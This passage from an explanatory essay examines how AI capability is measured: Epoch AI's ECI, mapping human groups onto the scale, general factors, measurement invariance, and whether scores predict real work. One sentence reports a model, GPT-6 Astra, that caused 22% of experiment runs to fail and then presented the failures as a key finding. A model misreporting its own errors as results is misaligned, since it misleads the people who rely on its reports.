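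Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method. The original version found the single set of values that best fitted the data. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, which lets Epoch AI calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 is 99%, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it is only 72%. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

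The new Bayesian method for estimating the ECI has a weakness at the top of the range, however, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The method can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 11 ECI points higher than 99% does. A model's other results reduce this effect, but it matters more as the best models saturate more benchmarks.

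Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some domains. Astra had the highest general score when Lee broke down its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Astra's general score had risen to 169 by November because Epoch AI fits all the data together, so each update can change every model's score.

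### Putting people on the scale

Both of the ECI's anchors are AI models, so a score of 174 doesn't show how a model compares with people. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add that comparison in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The lab collected human results from earlier publications, sorted the people into groups and fitted each group as if it were another model.

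| Group | Results behind the estimate | Level | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly crowd workers) | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (well educated, but in another field) | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | 2.54 | May 2025 |
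| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | 2.97 | Not stated |
| Top performer | MATH level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a level of 2.81, between those of the experts and the committee. The lab had moved the scale's zero, so these levels aren't directly comparable with the capabilities in the original paper.

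The data are far too imprecise to justify the two decimal places. The skilled generalists' 40% on MATH came from one computer science student. The top performer is a composite of a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist and the best GeoBench player. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. The forecast of October 2027 has a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028, but that interval leaves out uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale.

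The lab says the most immediate problem is sparse data, since most groups have only two to four results. It adds that the original studies differed in sample size, incentives, time limits and tools.

One reader objected that it is misleading to say that AI has passed average people, generalists and experts, because all of them are still employable. The lab replied that experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models, but agreed that this doesn't mean a model can do an expert's job. The labels would be clearer if they named the tests, as in "above the level of PhD holders on GPQA Diamond", which the data can support.

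### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

To get these levels, the lab removed eight of the original 38 benchmarks. The eight, which include ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and a visual physics test called VPCT, are easy for most people but have historically been hard for models. When the lab kept all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This was partly because the groups had taken different tests. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, and three volunteers got everything right on VPCT. Models did badly on such tests, so the fit rated them as difficult, and passing them greatly raised people's estimated ability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests and did not get this boost.

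The lab tried filling the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human's level was still too high. The lab suspects this was because nobody had tested average people on the hardest benchmarks.

More data would help rank the groups of people correctly, but it couldn't fully solve the problem of comparing them with models. On a single scale, whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If ordinary people beat a model at visual puzzles but lose to it at chemistry, no pair of capability values can reproduce both results.

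Removing the puzzles makes the fit look sensible, but it also removes many of the tests on which people did better than models. The finding that models passed the average human in December 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests.

### Four abilities instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the lab completed a version with four abilities. Each model or group of people has a level θ in each ability, and each benchmark has four loadings λ, which determine how much each ability counts. The expected score is

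c + (1 − c) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

where σ is the same S-curve as before, d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options.

An example with two abilities shows how this resolves the contradiction. In the hypothetical table below, all three tests have a difficulty of 1 and guessing is impossible. The puzzle test has a loading of 1 on puzzle ability, the science test 1 on science ability, and the mixed test 0.5 on each.

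| | Puzzle ability | Science ability | Puzzle test | Science test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | −1 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Model | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% | 50% |

The person does better on puzzles and the model does better on science, which a single ability scale cannot represent. They tie on the mixed test because the formula adds the abilities, so strength in one compensates for weakness in the other. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

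The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
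| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

The lead in science is the best supported of these results. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. But the lab thinks the lead reflects broad recall more than the ability to do research.

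Estimating the extra abilities takes a lot of data. The average model or group had only about six scores, and 94% of the possible results were missing. With so many gaps, quite different sets of abilities fit the scores about equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers.

The lab had to add two assumptions to get the same four abilities from each run. The first is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, though the data can override this. The second is a strict requirement that an expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist in every ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members.

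The second assumption is plausible, but it fixes in advance part of what the mapping was meant to establish. The committee of skilled generalists, for instance, has a single test result, which can't determine four abilities, so its position depends heavily on the assumed order. Defining the groups also takes judgement, and the olympiad medallist who helped define the top performer in March was classed as a domain expert by August.

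Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In the six, the best models had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence, and the trend would take them past experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. In the four, the best models were still below average people. For agentic capabilities, the four runs showed models about to overtake every human group, while in the six the trend would not take them past a committee of experts until mid-2027. The 95% intervals for these dates in the six runs span several years.

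The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves. A new fit might well give earlier dates for fluid intelligence.

Better human data would improve this method more than adding a fifth ability would. The lab wants experts to take easy tests and average people to take hard ones, so that it can rank the groups from results instead of assuming their order. Testing a few hundred people on both ARC-AGI puzzles and GPQA questions would be a good start.

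## Testing whether one score is justified

The sum of a set of test results may not mean much. Psychologists have argued for a century about what IQ means, and their methods suggest four checks for an AI composite: whether models that score higher on one ability tend to score higher on the others, whether each test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, whether the total predicts useful work, and whether there is one thing to measure at all.

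How much each check matters depends on what the builders claim. The ECI assumes that one underlying capability produces the scores on all its benchmarks, so it is justified only if those scores are correlated. The AGI Score is more like a consumer price index, which includes both rent and bread because households pay for both, whether or not the two prices move together. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues include both memory and hearing because well-educated adults have both. Weak correlations between domains wouldn't invalidate their total, but would make it a poor guide to any particular domain.

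### Do abilities rise together across models?

The first large studies of this question used small open models that are now obsolete. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) repeated the analysis more carefully.

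The researchers began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, and 50 near-copies of a model provide little more evidence than one. After removing those that were too similar, they had 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

All 66 correlations between pairs of the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The 65.6% is the average of the tests' squared loadings, which add up to 7.87.

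The comparison with people probably exaggerates how general the factor is. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may have inflated the factor, so they avoid calling it artificial general intelligence. Long tests also raised the correlations, because chance affects scores less when there are more questions. The median test had about 300 questions, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63.

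The tests didn't group as they do in people, either. The researchers expected four broad abilities from CHC theory, but that model didn't produce a sensible solution, and they found only one narrower factor, which merged reading with knowledge. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, one meant to test reasoning and the other knowledge. European history and health knowledge had a correlation of 0.94. The mathematics correlation was probably low because most models were close to guessing on those questions, where they averaged 33% and 31% on the two sets.

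*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one. This is compatible with finding a general factor, because several factors can be correlated and so share a general factor, as the broad abilities do in CHC theory.

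Newer benchmarks still rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If the categories reflected separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

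Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains of benchmark scores after removing the part they have in common. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave a positive weight to every benchmark listed. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the common component look somewhat stronger than it is.

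The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of operating computers and completing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

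A similar division appeared in 2026. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering. On GDPx, a test of professional tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A single score captures most of the differences between models, but it misses these differences in software engineering, which matter to anyone buying a coding assistant.

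### What a common factor could mean

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

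A strong general factor could be contingent on how developers spend their training budgets. In a hypothetical example, six developers each divide a budget between mathematics and writing, and each unit spent on a subject raises the model's score in that subject by one point.

| Training budget | Model focused on mathematics | Model focused on writing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Mathematics 25, writing 15 | Mathematics 15, writing 25 |
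| 80 | Mathematics 45, writing 35 | Mathematics 35, writing 45 |
| 120 | Mathematics 65, writing 55 | Mathematics 55, writing 65 |

Across the six models, the correlation between mathematics and writing scores is 0.83, and a single component captures 91% of the variation. The common factor is budget, and no model has a general ability that helps with both. At any given budget, a model that scores one point higher in one scores one point lower in the other.

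Real models also depend on a common resource. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many benchmarks meant to measure AI safety were highly correlated with general capabilities and with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A rising score on such a benchmark may therefore show only that developers are training larger models. Shared data could have the same effect, because most language models learn from much of the same public text. A developer who collects more of it will probably improve a model's performance in both history and law.

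The size of a model explains only part of the factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the general factor, so size accounted for about 29% of the variation in it. Suppose that every test also had a correlation of 0.54 with size. Among models of the same size, the average correlation between tests would then be

(0.73 − 0.54²) ÷ (1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.62

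which is still high. However, two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, so this calculation doesn't rule out compute or data as the main cause.

Time has a similar effect. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks when the models span a long period. Comparing only models released within a few months would avoid this. But recent models from the leading companies often have similar scores, so chance would account for more of the differences between them and push the correlations down.

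An experiment on one model would be better evidence than any correlation across models. Researchers could train a model further on mathematics alone and test whether its legal reasoning or planning also improved. Improvement there would support the deep explanation. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

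Epoch AI's analyst sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this explanation, although such training might still help with other tasks.

Even if models' scores on different benchmarks rise together only because developers improve everything at once, a single number can summarise the differences between models for as long as developers keep doing so. In that case, it would stop working if they specialised. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

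### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

Correlations among models can't show whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people who speak different languages or went to different kinds of school. They test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

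Suppose a test asks for a list of words from memory, and the expected score is

starting score + loading × ability

where ability is in standard deviations from the human average. A person has to remember the list, but a language model can still refer to it in its context window, which raises the model's starting score.

| | Starting score | Loading | Score at average ability | Score at two standard deviations above average |
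|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Models | 70 | 10 | 70 | 90 |

A person who scores 70 has an exceptional memory, but a model with the same score has only an average one. Saying that the model "matches the top 2% of people" would therefore overstate its memory, even though its score does match theirs.

Analysts usually check for invariance by testing whether the same tasks group together in both populations, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the starting scores are equal. If the loadings differ, the same increase in ability raises scores more in one group than in the other. If the starting scores differ, as they do here, the two groups' average scores aren't comparable.

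Nobody can observe ability directly, so the analyst needs some tests that are known to work the same way for people and models. Those with equal results on these tests should then get equal scores on the word list. It isn't clear which tests would qualify. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy and models find hard before its single scale ranked groups of people sensibly, which suggests that invariance fails badly for at least some tests.

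A machine's score therefore supports fewer predictions than a person's, as the program that took IQ tests showed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the example of models that answered PhD-level science questions correctly but miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a task nobody would think to give a physicist. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same point about law exams and school tests in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

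Da Pelo and colleagues tested this kind of inference for Centaur, the model trained on millions of human decisions. They used the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. Language models without Centaur's training, given only a description of the task, matched human choices about as well. Close agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that Centaur reaches its decisions as they do. The paper compares such systems with an aeroplane, which flies but not in the way a bird does. The mechanism can matter even to someone who cares only about results, because an aeroplane that does very well on a test of flying speed still can't land on a branch.

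Many benchmarks have more basic problems. In *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. About half the benchmarks relied on vague or contested definitions of that ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

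One of the review's eight recommendations is to separate the target ability from everything else a task requires. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of logic puzzles but puts only 80% of its answers in the required format. If the two kinds of error are independent, it will score 72% for "reasoning". People rarely lose marks this way, so comparing the model's score with theirs would understate its reasoning ability.

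Combining scores from ten domains tends to cancel out random errors, but errors in the same direction remain. For example, if every domain uses multiple-choice questions, a model that is good at eliminating wrong answers will gain points in all ten.

Invariance between people and machines matters less if the goal is only to rank models, but the test must still work the same way for every model. It won't if only some models can keep their reasoning between moves.

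### Does the score predict useful work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees and counted how many requirements each piece of work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

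They would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one research task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 put too much information into it. Both models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

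The next round, in November, included two newer models that roughly tie on the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

A gap of 17 points could make a large difference in practice. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements and is acceptable only if it meets them all. If mistakes are independent, a model with an 82% chance of meeting each requirement will produce acceptable work about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰), and one with a 65% chance only about 1% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a model that meets two thirds of the requirements doesn't save two thirds of the work.

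This comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and the test is small. If the November round also had 11 equally weighted tasks, two tasks that Fable did perfectly and Astra failed completely would be enough to produce a 17-point gap. Epoch AI's work also isn't typical of the economy. On GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, finance and law, GPT-6.2 Astra came first. But Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. So "useful work" may be no easier to reduce to one number than intelligence is.

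The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, with 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator and didn't match the crude 3D model supplied with it.

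The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Better harnesses account for some of the increase. By mid-2026, for example, each model worked with a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would.

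These results fit the ECI rather well.

| Model | ECI | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Level with Astra in October | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra tied on the ECI and did about equally well at freelance work, and the other two models were also in the order expected from their scores. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and the tests used different harnesses. Still, the ECI seems to be a reasonable guide to large differences between models, but Epoch AI's own tasks show that it can miss important differences between models with similar scores.

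The Remote Labor Index also shows that a convenient measure can be good for comparing models and still badly overstate what they can do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, calibrated it on older models, and then tried it on two new ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. Yet the judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. David Rein of METR similarly says in Science News that developers' benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about their real-world abilities.

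How hard a task is for people doesn't predict a model's success either. On these projects, models did no worse at work that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but needed only minutes for some work that takes people hours.

Even success on work tasks doesn't translate directly into economic effects. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, but Epoch AI noted that AI's effects on the economy remained muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the task is and whom to ask about it. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they don't think a high score would mean AI could take over a whole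 profession.

This check is largely irrelevant to the AGI Score, which Hendrycks and colleagues say measures cognitive abilities and doesn't directly predict automation. For example, GPT-5 scored 57% on their measure but matched professionals on fewer than 2% of freelance projects.

A proper study would take twenty or more models of about the same age and test whether their total scores predict success at several kinds of work, and whether the relevant domain score predicts it better. If the software engineering score predicts coding work more accurately than the total does, a software company has no reason to use the total.

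### Is there one thing to measure?

Some psychologists think that giving a single score for general intelligence rests on a mistake. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but for the same reason they are poor at long-term planning.

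If Gopnik is right about such conflicts, an average score can hide them. A system with 80% for flexible learning and 40% for planning would have the same average as one with those scores swapped, although the first resembles a child and the second a cautious administrator. A single mind might not even be able to get full marks in both. Developers of AI systems may be able to get round this by running one copy with settings that favour exploration and another with settings that favour planning. Whether the pair should count as one system is again a question about test conditions.

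People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't refute Gopnik. The correlation could arise without any single ability inside each person, as it did among the six hypothetical models. Still, Gopnik's argument doesn't rule out a useful total score. Physical fitness combines abilities that can conflict, such as strength and endurance, yet a doctor can sensibly describe one patient as fitter than another.

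Another objection is that the measures are centred on people, and specifically those of a particular time and place. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks IQ tests reflect current cultural values. Teenagers now learn calculus, which was beyond nearly everyone a few hundred years ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. The AGI Score includes calculus under mathematics, so a brilliant scholar from 1500 would lose points for not knowing it.

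A low total on a composite based on human abilities can mean that a system is less capable than people or just that it is different from them. A machine that proves new theorems but can't follow a rhythm loses points for the rhythm and gets nothing extra for theorems beyond the level of an educated adult. Such a composite is a reasonable test of whether a machine can do what people can, but it would be a poor measure of intelligence in general or of how dangerous a system is. Legg and Hutter's universal measure doesn't use humans as the reference, but nobody can calculate it.

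People also disagree about what a single score should measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. It fails under DeepMind's levels, the AGI Score and Chollet's definition based on learning new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI has replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, so the details are debatable, but the main finding, that the answer depends on the definition, is convincing. The definitions refer to different quantities, so more accurate tests won't make their results agree.

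Even if everyone accepted the quantity being measured, it might lack a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares the ECI with IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Going from IQ 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Claims that progress has doubled in speed depend on the size of such steps, so a different scale could make the doubling disappear.

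### The case for one number

These objections don't rule out many uses of a single score, because those uses depend only on how the score ranks systems, not on the size of the differences between them. Suppose the first closed model to reach 160 on some index did so in April, and an open-weight model reached it in October. The open-weight model is six months behind, and stretching or compressing the scale would not change that. Mantell and Stewart report the gap in cybersecurity this way and put open-weight models six to seven months behind.

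Tracking progress over several years also requires some way of combining tests because, as Epoch AI points out, single benchmarks saturate too soon. Reporting only separate results would leave one set of benchmarks for 2023 and a different set for 2026, with little to connect them.

A single score also makes it harder for companies to pick only the results that favour them. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and chance decides which one leads in each of ten unrelated domains. Each developer has an 89% chance of leading in at least one domain (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so nearly all of them can claim a lead somewhere, but only one can have the highest total, barring a tie. If an independent organisation has published the scoring method in advance, the public can hold a company to its score even when the score is disappointing.

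This works only if the company doesn't control the method. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes auditing each definition of AGI for who wrote it, who benefits from it, who checks the results and who may change it. The same questions apply to a composite, because the choice of weights and type of mean can change the ranking. There would be little accountability if one of the competitors produced the total.

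Finally, a school that can afford only one AI system for all its staff can't buy the best model for each domain, so it has to weigh performance in some domains against performance in others. A published total with stated weights is easier to criticise than a purchasing manager's general impression. The school can sensibly use the total to draw up a shortlist, then test those models on its own work. Someone with a specific need, such as transcribing interviews, can ignore the total.

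The arguments for a single score therefore support publishing it, but not on its own. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales that Zhou and colleagues used, points out that an aggregate score does little to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Relying on the score also means assuming that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system, which is unlikely for a model with millions of different users.

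Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the capability profile along with the AGI Score, as they do in their own results. A high total alone could hide a severe weakness, such as a lack of long-term memory. Hernández-Orallo told Science News that developers often publish only one accuracy figure per benchmark, but that researchers need to know which types of question a model got right and wrong. With that information, someone who disagreed with a benchmark's choice of domains could regroup the questions and calculate a different profile.
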